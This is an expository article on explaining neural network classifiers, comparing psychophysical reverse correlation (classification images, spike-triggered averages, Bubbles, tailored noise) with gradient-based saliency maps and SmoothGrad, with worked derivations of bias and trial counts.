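# Explaining neural network classifiers: reverse correlation, saliency maps and feature attribution compared

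## What is there to explain about a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the sorting from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They can be very accurate, but the people who trained them usually cannot tell why a particular input got its label. Two families of methods try to explain this. Reverse correlation, which comes from neuroscience and psychophysics (the experimental study of how perception depends on the physical stimulus), feeds a system random variations of its input and relates them to its responses. Saliency maps and feature attributions start from one input and assign each part of it a number for its role in the output. The people who invented these methods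 were not all asking the same question, so this section first describes what a classifier computes, and then what someone might want to know about it.

### From pixels to a label

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits. It is a convenient example because it is small and its task is easy to picture. Each input $x$ is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 input features, one brightness value per pixel. The network computes ten numbers from these features, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The number for a class $c$ is called the classifier score of that class, written $S_c(x)$. The network labels the image with the class that has the highest score.

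The label omits much of the information in the scores. If a scrawled seven gets a score of 9.1 for "7" and 7.8 for "1", the label is 7, and it would still be 7 if the score for "1" were far lower. Many programs convert the scores $S_c$ into probabilities $P_c$ with the softmax formula, $P_c = \exp(S_c) / \sum_k \exp(S_k)$. The probability of "7" can then go up because the score for "7" rose or because the other nine scores fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the raw scores for this reason.

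How does the network get from 784 numbers to ten? The simplest possible classifier would use a weighted sum:

$$S_c(x) = w_{c,1}x_1 + w_{c,2}x_2 + \dots + w_{c,784}x_{784} + b_c$$

Here each weight $w_{c,i}$ sets how much pixel $i$ counts for or against class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Such a classifier would leave little to explain, because anyone could arrange the 784 weights for "7" as a picture, the template for that class, and see where brightness raises or lowers the score.

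A neural network computes layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them. A unit $j$ in one layer takes the outputs $x_i$ of the layer below, computes $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i + b_j$, and passes on $f(z_j)$. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Borji and Lin's network has two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, two pooling layers, which condense neighbouring values into one, and a last layer that produces the ten scores. The nonlinear steps make the network hard to interpret. A unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer, and whether it outputs zero depends on many pixels together. So the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and no single list of 784 weights describes what the network does with a seven.

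A training program sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them step by step so that the correct class tends to get the highest score on a set of labelled examples, the training data. The training data for the digits consist of 60,000 images. Simonyan and colleagues trained a much larger network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin's network labelled 99.2% of a separate set of test digits correctly, but this accuracy doesn't show what the network based its labels on.

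One more piece of mathematics is needed, the gradient. For each pixel $i$, the partial derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score for class $c$ changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay put. The gradient collects all 784 of these rates, so it has the same shape as the image. Close to a given image $x_0$ it gives a linear stand-in for the network:

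$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0} (x_i - x_{0,i})$$

The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights for every image, but a network's gradient changes from image to image. For example, a made-up classifier of two-pixel images might have the score $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At brightness values of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 and both derivatives are 1. At 0.2 and 0.3, the score and both derivatives are 0, because no tiny change lifts the sum of the pixels above 1. Turning both pixels up to full brightness would still raise the score to 1, so the gradient, which describes tiny changes, can miss the effect of a large one.

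The gradient with respect to the input takes little computation. Backpropagation, which training programs use to find how each weight affects the error, can also compute this gradient in a single backward pass through the network.

### What "why this label?" can mean

Suppose the network labels the scrawled digit 7 and someone asks why. There are at least five things this person could be after.

**Which parts of this input mattered?** *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution as a list with one number per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the output. Even "contribution" can be read in two ways. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. If the person puts 1,000 into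 the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of the predicted capital and the second for only 100. But an extra unit of money adds 10 to the prediction if it goes into the second investment, and only 1.05 if it goes into the first. Which investment mattered more depends on whether the person wants to decide where to put more money or explain the predicted total.

**What does the classifier look for in general?** The answer no longer depends on the scrawled seven. It is the pattern that raises the score for "7" whatever the input image. Simonyan and colleagues defined one precise version of the problem, which is to find the image $I$ that maximizes $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert^2$, where the second term is a penalty that keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. In reverse correlation, the goal is instead to find the template that best accounts for the classifier's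 responses to random inputs.

**What change would alter the label?** The pixels that need to change can be blank ones. A 3 differs from an 8 mostly by the gaps on its left side, so turning a 3 into an 8 requires filling those gaps. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had chemists in mind in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. In drug discovery, chemists modify a promising molecule to improve its properties. If a classifier labels the molecule as harmful, a chemist wants to know what to change, and in which direction.

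**Does it rely on something it should not?** The standard reference for this worry is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which describes a horse classifier that relied on a copyright watermark in the photographs. Answering this question requires a standard from outside the network, because nothing in the weights marks a feature as illegitimate. Somebody has to know that a watermark is not part of a horse.

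**Does it decide as people do?** Equal accuracy is not enough to show this, since a network and a person can choose the same labels using different features. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a network can count as equivalent to a person only if it processes equivalent features of the stimulus. Answering the question therefore requires data from both people and the network, preferably on the same images.

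### Local or global, white-box or black-box, model or data

An explanation of one decision is local, and an explanation of a classifier's general behaviour is global. It is tempting to think that the global kind is just the average of the local ones, but averaging can destroy the very thing that matters. Baehrens and colleagues worked with measurements of 150 iris flowers, where the task was to tell the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. For a *setosa* flower, then, bigger petals would be evidence for *versicolor*, and for a *virginica* flower they would be evidence against it. Average over both species and the two effects pull against each other, although petal size is the best clue in either case. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Ancona and colleagues write "local" for the effect of tiny changes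 to an input and "global" for the effect of a feature measured against a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. Both of these concern a single decision, so both are local in the more common sense.)

An investigator's access to a classifier also affects what they can find out. With white-box access, they have the weights and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, they can only send in inputs and record the outputs, as is the case for anyone studying a human observer and for many people using a company's classifier over the internet. Some black boxes return scores and others only labels. Labels alone are harder to work with, because a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged. Baehrens and colleagues got around this by having the classifier label as many points as they needed, fitting a smooth substitute to those labels and taking the substitute's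 gradient. Strictly speaking, the resulting explanation is of the substitute rather than the original classifier.

Black-box methods need more queries, which is a bigger problem when the classifier is a person than when it is a network. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* (Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2013), a study of how people tell "aba" from "ada", each listener judged 10,000 noisy recordings in sessions spread over up to a week. Borji and Lin could run a million small noise images through a network in about two minutes.

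Facts about the model also differ from facts about the data. Baehrens and colleagues drew this distinction using the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable class given the input. Explaining it would show which features really go with which class. But nobody knows the true probabilities, so people have to use a trained approximation, and explanations of it are facts about the model. For example, some people write a seven with a short bar through the stem. The bar is good evidence for "7" in the data, but a network may ignore it because the top stroke is enough. Conversely, a pixel in the extreme corner may be dark in every training image, so the data contain no evidence of what a bright pixel there would mean, yet the network's score may still change when an experimenter brightens it. A doctor who wants to learn which symptoms go with a disease needs facts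 about the data, but those facts may badly mislead an engineer who has to approve a diagnostic program and needs to know what the model does.

### Two lineages

Reverse correlation began in hearing research. Ahumada (2001) recalls in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* that in 1965, when he was a graduate student in Los Angeles looking for a thesis topic, two researchers there suggested taping the noisy sounds of a tone-detection experiment and searching them for features that went with the listeners' answers. In the thesis work, published as *Detection of Tones Masked by Noise* (Ahumada, 1967), four listeners heard 60 short bursts of noise, about half of them containing a faint tone, and Ahumada correlated their answers with the energy of each burst in frequency bands of different widths. A year later, de Boer and Kuyper applied the idea to nerve cells by examining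 the noise that preceded each spike (the electrical pulse of a neuron). Erich Sutter did this for the visual cortex of cats in 1975, using a camera triggered by the spikes so that the images were summed on film, as Ringach and Shapley (2004) describe in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*. In 1996 Ahumada used a task in which the observer judged whether two line segments were level to produce the first visual classification images, which are the average noise behind one response minus the average noise behind the other. The analysis is much the same whether the response is a spike or a button press, as Victor (2005) pointed out in *Analyzing Receptive Fields, Classification Images and Functional Images*, and a network's label works just as well. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) presented a machine recognition method inspired by human classification images. Borji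 and Lin then applied the technique to the networks themselves.

The other lineage comes from machine learning. When Baehrens and colleagues wrote their paper, the usual tools ranked features for a whole training set at once. The notable exception was the decision tree, where anyone can read off the chain of simple tests that led to a label. Their paper proposed explaining individual predictions of any kind of classifier with the gradient of the class probability at the input. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks and photographs, displaying the size of the gradient at each pixel as a picture called a saliency map. Around the same time, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey patch across the image to see where covering it lowered the probability of the correct class. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which followed in 2015, distributes the score backwards,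 layer by layer, to the pixels. Integrated Gradients and SHAP appeared in 2017. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and SHAP divides the credit among features by a rule from game theory. Both are still widely used on text, tabular data and images.

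## How does reverse correlation work?

Reverse correlation uses a system's responses to random inputs to estimate which features of the input drive those responses. The calculation is little more than averaging, but it is hard to know when to trust the result.

### The experiment, step by step

Say the system is the digit network, and the question is what makes it choose "7" over "1". An experimenter would proceed like this:

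1. Pick a base image, such as a smudge that gets about the same classifier score for "7" as for "1".
2. Draw white noise: one random number per pixel, independent of all the others, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Add the noise to the base image, or show it alone on plain grey, and feed this probe to the network.
4. Record which of the two scores is higher.
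5. Repeat thousands of times. Average the noise from the "7" trials, average the noise from the "1" trials, and subtract.

As a formula:

$$C = \frac{1}{N_7}\sum_{t:\,r_t=7} n_t \;-\; \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{t:\,r_t=1} n_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the noise on trial $t$, $r_t$ is the response, and $N_7$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of trials with each response. The classification image $C$ has one value per pixel. A positive value means that the noise at that pixel tended to be brighter when the network answered "7". The averages don't include the base image.

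Experiments on people usually have two base images, X and Y, because an observer needs a task with a right answer. That makes four kinds of trial, and Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, average the noise within each kind before combining:

$$C = (\bar n_{XX} + \bar n_{YX}) - (\bar n_{XY} + \bar n_{YY})$$

The first letter stands for the image shown and the second for the answer given.

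For a single neuron the response is a number of spikes, and the counterpart of the classification image is the spike-triggered average:

$$a = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, s_t}{\sum_t f_t}$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the random stimulus in a short window before time $t$, and $f_t$ is the number of spikes at time $t$. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, recorded from cells in monkey retinas while a screen showed a flickering checkerboard of random colours, so the average was a short film. For one cell, the film showed a bright spot with a faint dark ring around it 45 milliseconds before the spike. It was plain grey more than about 200 milliseconds before the spike, so the cell's spikes did not depend on what the screen had shown before then.

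The spike-triggered average needs no subtraction because the noise averages to zero overall. For the same reason, the two formulas give the same picture up to a scale factor. For example, if half the answers are "7", the average noise for "1" is the negative of the average noise for "7", so $C$ is twice the average noise for "7".

### Why the average recovers the template

Suppose the system computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ of its input and responds with probability $g(w \cdot x)$ (for a neuron, $g$ gives the average number of spikes). Here $g$ can be a hard threshold, a curve that levels off, or almost any other function of one number. A classifier whose scores are weighted sums fits this description. When choosing between "7" and "1", it answers "7" if $S_7 - S_1$ is positive, so the template for this choice is the difference between the two lists of weights, $w_7 -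 w_1$. The base image only adds a constant to the sum, which moves the threshold.

Chichilnisky's proof that the average is proportional to $w$ uses symmetry and needs no calculus. White Gaussian noise is radially symmetric, so any two noise patterns of the same length are equally likely, whatever their direction. Suppose a system has two pixels and the template $w = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the noise pattern is $n = (1.0, -0.5)$. The weighted sum is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. Reflecting $n$ across the line through $w$ gives $n^* = (-0.2, 1.1)$, which has the same length and is therefore just as likely. Its weighted sum is $-0.16 + 0.66 = 0.5$, so the system responds to both patterns in the same way. The two patterns add up to $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is $w$.

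Every noise pattern has such a partner, and each pair adds up to a multiple of $w$:

$$n + n^* = 2\,\frac{w \cdot n}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For any $g$, both members of a pair have equal weight in the average, so the whole average is also a multiple of $w$.

Gaussian noise also lets us work out how large the classification image should be. Let the system answer "yes" when $w \cdot n$ is above zero and "no" otherwise, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The template $(0.8, 0.6)$ has length 1, so $w \cdot n$ is itself a normal random number with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean on "yes" trials is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, and on "no" trials it is $-0.80$. The part of the noise at right angles to $w$ is independent of the answer and averages to zero in both groups. The expected classification image is therefore

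$$C = 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;(0.8,\ 0.6) \approx (1.28,\ 0.96)$$

The ratio of the two pixel values is right, but their absolute size means little, because a system with the template $(8, 6)$ would give the same answer on every trial and so produce the same classification image.

The experimenter can then use the template to estimate $g$, by computing $w \cdot n$ for every trial, grouping trials with similar values and plotting the average response of each group. Chichilnisky used the completed model to predict how retinal cells would respond to new noise. For one cell, the model's typical error was 0.384 spikes per time bin. Averaging nine recordings of the cell's response to the same noise and using the average to predict a tenth gave an error of 0.382, so the model predicted about as well as nine repeats of the experiment. For a second cell, the model was somewhat less accurate than the average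 of many repeats, with an error of 0.499 against 0.465.

All of this depends on assuming a weighted sum. Without that assumption, one would have to measure the response in every region of the input space. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004) point out in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli* that the data needed for this grow exponentially with the number of features. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$ images to try.

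### When the average goes wrong

A classifier trained on both white digits on black paper and black digits on white paper may respond to a stroke whether the stroke is lighter or darker than its surroundings. Noise that resembles the stroke then produces the same response as its photographic negative, so the two cancel in the average. In general, if $g$ is symmetric around zero, the expected average is zero, however strongly the system responds to the pattern. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, simulated a standard model of a "complex cell" in the visual cortex, which squares the outputs of two templates and adds them. After 50,000 random stimuli and 4,298 spikes, the spike-triggered average still had no visible structure.

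A system with several templates can also produce a plausible but misleading average, because the average is a weighted mixture of the templates and may resemble none of them. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that squared and added the positive outputs of four templates, each a stripe of a different orientation. The average was a round spot with a surround. Anyone who took it at face value would have concluded that orientation did not matter to this cell, although each of the four templates depended on orientation. Deep networks usually have this problem.

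The noise can be at fault as well. Many experimenters like binary noise, in which every pixel is either black or white, because its high contrast produces more responses. But binary noise is not radially symmetric. Go back to the template $(0.8, 0.6)$ with a threshold at zero, and let each pixel be $+1$ or $-1$. The four possible patterns give these sums:

| Noise pattern | Weighted sum | Answer |
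|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | 1.4 | yes |
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.2 | yes |
| $(-1, 1)$ | −0.2 | no |
| $(-1, -1)$ | −1.4 | no |

The average noise on "yes" trials is $(1, 0)$. The second pixel averages zero, although its weight is three quarters of the first pixel's. More trials would only make this wrong answer more precise. Simoncelli and colleagues found similar biases in simulations with sparse noise, where only one pixel differs from grey at a time, and with noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

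The bias is often milder than this toy case suggests. Chichilnisky notes that it disappears if the system is exactly linear, or linear with negative outputs cut off at zero. It also shrinks when many pixels contribute a little each, because a sum of many binary numbers is almost Gaussian. The bias is a problem when a few pixels dominate the decision, and the experimenter does not know in advance whether they do.

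### Whitening and spike-triggered covariance

If the noise is Gaussian but neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, the average comes out proportional to $\Sigma w$ instead of $w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. With a correlation of 0.5 between two pixels of unit variance, the template $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives an average proportional to $(1.1, 1.0)$, so the two pixels look more alike than they are. The remedy is to undo the correlation:

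$$\hat w \propto \Sigma^{-1} a$$

Applied to $(1.1, 1.0)$, this gives back $(0.8, 0.6)$. People call the correction whitening because it is equivalent to turning the correlated noise into white noise before averaging. It greatly amplifies random error where the noise hardly varied, because the experiment measured little there and the correction divides by a tiny variance. Whitening also doesn't help with binary noise, whose pixels are already uncorrelated.

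For symmetric responses and multiple templates, one can look at the spread of the noise instead of its mean. Spike-triggered covariance is the covariance matrix of the stimuli that led to a spike:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{spike}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (s_n - a)(s_n - a)^{T}$$

Here $N$ is the number of spikes and $s_n$ is the stimulus before the $n$-th spike. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in stimulus space, and its eigenvalue is the variance of these stimuli along that direction. Suppose the two-pixel system responds whenever $w \cdot n$ is above 1 or below $-1$. The noise that triggers responses then has a mean of zero, but its variance along $(0.8, 0.6)$ is about 2.5, compared with 1 for the noise as a whole. At right angles to that direction, the variance is still 1. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue therefore recovers the template. In the simulated complex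 cell, two of the 48 directions had clearly raised variances, and they spanned the same plane as the cell's two templates. A variance below that of the raw noise points to a feature that suppresses the response.

The eigenvectors can be expected only to span the same plane as the true templates. They are at right angles to each other by construction, whether or not the templates are, so an individual eigenvector may not correspond to any part of the mechanism. The method also requires Gaussian noise, which is a stricter condition than radial symmetry. When Schwartz and colleagues gave binary noise to a simulated cell with two suppressive templates, the analysis found four. The matrix also has many distinct entries to estimate, about 308,000 for a 28×28 image and more than 11 billion for a 224×224 colour image, a common input size for photograph classifiers.

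Schwartz and colleagues check whether a result could be due to chance by shifting the spikes in time relative to the stimuli, which destroys any true connection between them, and repeating the analysis 1,000 times. They treat an average or an eigenvalue as real only if it lies outside the range that the shifted data produce. For a classifier, shuffling the labels among the probes serves the same purpose.

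### What it costs in trials

The worked example had two pixels. With more pixels, each one carries less of the same total signal. To derive how much less, we assume a template of length 1 spread evenly over $d$ pixels, so each weight has size $1/\sqrt d$, and a threshold that makes the two answers equally common.

The expected value of the classification image at each pixel is then

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma}{\sqrt d} \approx \frac{1.6\,\sigma}{\sqrt d}$$

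The random error comes from averaging noise over $N/2$ trials in each group. Each average has a variance of $2\sigma^2/N$, the difference between them has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$, and so the standard error at each pixel is $2\sigma/\sqrt N$. The ratio of signal to error is $0.8\sqrt{N/d}$. To get a signal of three standard errors per pixel, one needs

$$N = \frac{9\pi}{2}\, d \approx 14\,d$$

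That makes about 11,000 trials for a 28×28 image. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 features and needs about 2.1 million trials. These numbers don't depend on the noise level $\sigma$, as long as the system is a weighted sum with a threshold in the middle.

Three standard errors is a reasonable target but not a strict cutoff. Reaching it takes about 14 trials per pixel, and the correlation between the classification image and the true template is then about 0.95. At one standard error, which takes about 1.6 trials per pixel, the correlation is 0.71, and a person might well make out the shape. About 400 of the 150,528 values in a picture would pass even the three-error criterion by chance alone.

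Reverse correlation needs more trials when one answer is rare or responses are inconsistent. If one answer comes on only one trial in 100, the same calculation gives about 125 trials per pixel, so experimenters keep the two answers roughly balanced. People and neurons don't always respond the same way to the same input. If this internal noise adds as much variance to the decision as the external noise does, the number of trials doubles. A network with fixed weights has no internal noise. If it returns scores, correlating the external noise with a linear score instead of a yes-or-no answer reduces the requirement to 9 trials per pixel.

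The rule has the same form as a result that Schwartz and colleagues report for neurons. They found that the angle between the estimated and true templates shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, where $N$ is the number of spikes. Their rule of thumb for the visual cortex is stricter, at least 100 spikes per dimension, but they wanted to recover several templates from noisy cells.

Running this many trials is nearly impractical with human observers. In the "aba"/"ada" experiment by Varnet and colleagues, listeners needed about three hours for 10,000 trials. At that pace, 2.1 million trials would take about 640 hours. Much of the later work on reverse correlation tries to reduce the number of trials needed.

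### Bubbles

In 2001 Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns proposed a variant that hides most of the picture instead of adding noise to it. The observer sees an image, a face for example, through a few soft-edged holes at random positions, and has to say whether it is a man or a woman. If the holes happen to fall on useful parts of the face, the answer is more likely to be right. The analysis adds up the masks from the correct trials and divides by the sum of all the masks, pixel by pixel:

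$$B = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct}} m_t}{\sum_{\text{all}} m_t}$$

The mask $m_t$ is close to 1 inside a hole and falls to 0 away from it. High values of $B$ mark the places that helped when they were visible.

Bubbles works with real pictures and also with videos. *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions* (Jalali, Martin and colleagues, 2018) used videos of tennis players, and about 30 people had to step left or right according to where the shot was going. Each person did a block of 384 trials for each type of shot, which was enough when the data were pooled across people. The useful information came between about 0.05 seconds before the racquet met the ball and 0.1 seconds after. The useful places were the path of the ball and, less obviously, the opponent's head.

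Murray and Gold objected on two counts. One is mathematical. They assumed an observer who matches the image against a template $T$ with some internal noise and has no bias towards either answer, and they worked out what Bubbles would show on average:

$$E[B] = u + v\,\big(b * b * \big(T \circ (I_X - I_Y)\big)\big)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $I_X$ and $I_Y$ are the two images to tell apart, $b$ is the shape of one hole, $*$ is blurring, and $u$ and $v$ are constants. The result is therefore blurred twice and blank wherever the two images are identical. Suppose the images are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ and the template is again $(0.8, 0.6)$. The images differ by $(1, 0)$, so the product is $(0.8, 0)$. The observer gives the second pixel a large weight, which additive noise would reveal but Bubbles cannot. Murray and Gold concluded that Bubbles is superfluous for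 such an observer, because the expected Bubbles image can be computed from the classification image but not the other way round.

The other objection is that the holes may change how people do the task. Murray and Gold tested this with four clipped discs, placed so that people see a square between them whose edges aren't drawn. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin, and observers had to say which it was. In a control version, all the discs faced the same way and no square appeared. Earlier experiments with additive noise had shown that people judged the control version from a single disc. Viewing it through about 30 small holes, all three observers used two or three discs, presumably whichever ones they could see. For the version with the square, the noise experiments had shown that people relied on the empty space along the imaginary edges. Bubbles could not have revealed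 this, because a hole over blank background shows nothing.

Gosselin and Schyns replied, and Murray and Gold (2004) answered them point by point in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. According to Murray and Gold, Gosselin and Schyns argued that the template observer is too simple a model to set rules for vision research, and that the template could be recovered by using single-pixel holes and dividing the result by $I_X - I_Y$. Murray and Gold answered that the division is impossible where the images are equal and hopelessly noisy where they are nearly equal, and that people often use exactly those places. On changed strategies, Gosselin and Schyns reported a face experiment in which the two methods gave roughly similar results, and noted that people often see partly covered objects in everyday life. Murray and Gold responded that the absence of a problem in one task doesn't remove the problem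 in another, and that a further face experiment in Gosselin and Schyns's reply had used 400 to 700 tiny holes, whereas earlier Bubbles studies had used about 25 larger ones.

The two sides disagreed less on that last point than it seems. Murray and Gold had themselves suggested multiplying every pixel by a random number close to 1, so that the whole image stays visible and only its contrast varies randomly. They agreed that using many tiny holes is nearly equivalent.

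The mathematical objection applies fully to any neural network classifier that behaves roughly like a template. The reply that a template is too simple a model also applies, and is stronger here, because a deep network is much further from a weighted sum than the cases the formula covers. The worry about strategies seems at first not to apply, since a network with fixed weights doesn't learn during the experiment or look for whatever the holes happen to show. It also has no attention that a sudden patch of light could draw. Jalali and colleagues suspected that this effect had distorted their results when the holes also appeared and disappeared over time.

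The same misleading result can arise even without any change in the network. Suppose the score for "7" is the larger of two numbers, 3 from the top stroke and 2 from the stem. In the intact image, the score depends only on the stroke, and small changes to the stem make no difference. If the stroke is covered, the score depends on the stem. A Bubbles experiment would mark both, just as it marked several discs for the human observers. This is a correct answer to which parts are enough to get the label, but a wrong answer to what the label of the intact image depends on. The same caution applies to RISE, a machine learning version of the procedure that averages random masks weighted by a network's score.

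Adding strong noise to a base image can also change which units are active, so the resulting classification image describes the network around that base image and at that noise level.

### Noise that resembles the images

In the figure of $14d$ trials, $d$ is the number of independent ways in which the probes can vary, which need not equal the number of pixels. If an experimenter builds all the noise from 50 fixed patterns, there are only 50 weights to estimate, so about 700 trials are enough. However, the experiment cannot measure any part of the template that the 50 patterns cannot form.

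A less drastic way to save trials is to keep the noise unchanged and build the assumption into the analysis. Varnet and colleagues divided their noise into 1,380 small cells of time and frequency. The rule above would require about 19,000 trials for that many cells, but each listener had done 10,000. They fitted a generalized linear model, which expresses the probability of one answer as $\Phi(\beta \cdot x + s)$. Here $x$ is the noise power in each cell, $\beta$ is the classification image, $s$ is the effect of the word actually played and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve. The fit included a penalty for differences between neighbouring cells, which favours smooth images but would blur a template with sharp edges. It also didn't require Gaussian inputs, which matters because sound power isn't Gaussian. The resulting images pointed to the second formant transition, a quick glide in one of the voice's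 resonances, as the cue that separates "b" from "d". Phoneticians had suspected this since the 1950s, so the result gives some reassurance that the method works.

Recent vision research has tried to reduce the number of trials needed by changing the noise. Duwell and Greenberg (2025) write in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation* that human experiments usually require 5,000 to 10,000 trials. Their program cuts windows of various sizes out of the base images and combines the pieces into noise with nearly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the originals. They tested it on simulated observers who judged the tilt of coarse stripes, the tilt of fine stripes, or whether a face was smiling. In all three tasks, noise made from the task's own images gave better results than white noise or noise made from the other tasks' images,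 and 1,000 trials were enough for a readable picture.

*Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments Revealing Differences in Object Grouping Cues* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026) then tested tailored noise on people. Observers judged which way a pair of rectangles was turned, and either the brightness of the rectangles or a thin outline showed what belonged together. Eight people did the brightness task and seven did the outline task. Tailored noise gave readable classification images from fewer than 1,000 trials, while white noise did not give them even with all 3,750. The images also differed between the tasks in a plausible way, with whole objects standing out when brightness was the cue and mainly the covered regions standing out when the outline was.

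That is a large reduction, but a readable picture can still be wrong. Averages of correlated noise tend towards $\Sigma w$, so noise with the texture of the base images pulls the result towards that texture. Even if the observer answers at random, smooth noise averages out to smooth blobs, which are easier to mistake for real features than the speckle left by white noise. A comparison with shuffled answers can rule out pure chance, but it doesn't remove this bias. Duwell and Greenberg found in the simulations that the detail in the noise affected which features the classification image emphasised, and they describe the choice of noise as a kind of filter. The noise may also change how people do the task. Conrey and Gold (2009) compared classification images for white noise and for noise with only coarse detail, and concluded that observers were probably using different strategies in the two.

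Other researchers want structured probes because people don't see white noise in daily life. Probes with the statistics of natural scenes introduce distortions, and the 2025 study *Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization* tested five ways of correcting them in human observers. Earlier tests had been on single neurons. The two best methods were logistic regression, which is closely related to the model that Varnet and colleagues used, and a search for "maximally informative dimensions", which looks for the template $w$ whose sum $w \cdot x$ gives the most information about the response. The search works with almost any probes, but it takes much more computation, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that it can get stuck on a template that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The 2025 experiments also found plausible situations in which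 both methods gave misleading templates.

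## How do saliency maps and feature attributions work?

Reverse correlation takes thousands of probes, whereas most saliency maps start from the gradient, which takes a single backward pass. But the numbers that different methods put on the pixels don't all mean the same thing. A function of two features is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

The function resembles a classifier that responds only when two pixels are both bright. The example input is $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2. Some methods also need a baseline, which here is $(0, 0)$, with an output of 0.

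### Sensitivity to small changes

The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, which at this input is $(1, 2)$. Raising the first feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by 0.02. The gradient describes the effect of a small change in each feature, but it doesn't explain how the output came to be 2.

To make a picture out of the gradient, Simonyan and colleagues computed it for the raw classifier score and dropped the signs. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel $k$, and they kept the largest:

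$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

A bright spot in this saliency map is a pixel where a slight change, up or down, would change the score a lot. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used the maps to find objects in photographs, since such pixels were expected to lie on the object. The most salient 5% of pixels served as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation program then used these samples to separate the object from the background, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In a 2013 contest, this procedure failed to locate the object in 46.4% of images, even with five guesses each. The winning method failed in 29.9%, but it was trained on the locations of objects, unlike the saliency method.

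On photographs, plain gradient maps usually look like static that is somewhat denser around the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested a reason. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction, too little for a person to notice or for the label to change, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives fluctuated sharply. A gradient at one exact point may therefore tell us little about the neighbourhood, and their remedy was to average it over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

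$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The maps looked best when the noise level $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel. Increasing the number of copies beyond about 50 made little visible difference.

The result is still a sensitivity, but of a blurred version of the classifier, as Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of attribution methods. The average gradient is exactly the gradient of $\tilde f(x) = \mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, the score averaged over the noise. This holds only if the derivatives keep their signs. Some programs average absolute values, and the result is then not the gradient of any smoothed model. For $f = x_1x_2$, the blurring does not change the gradient, and SmoothGrad gives $(1, 2)$ again.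 It does change the gradient for the earlier made-up classifier with the score $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At $(0.2, 0.3)$ the original gradient is zero, but with $\sigma = 0.2$ about 4% of the noisy copies cross the threshold, so SmoothGrad gives about $(0.04, 0.04)$.

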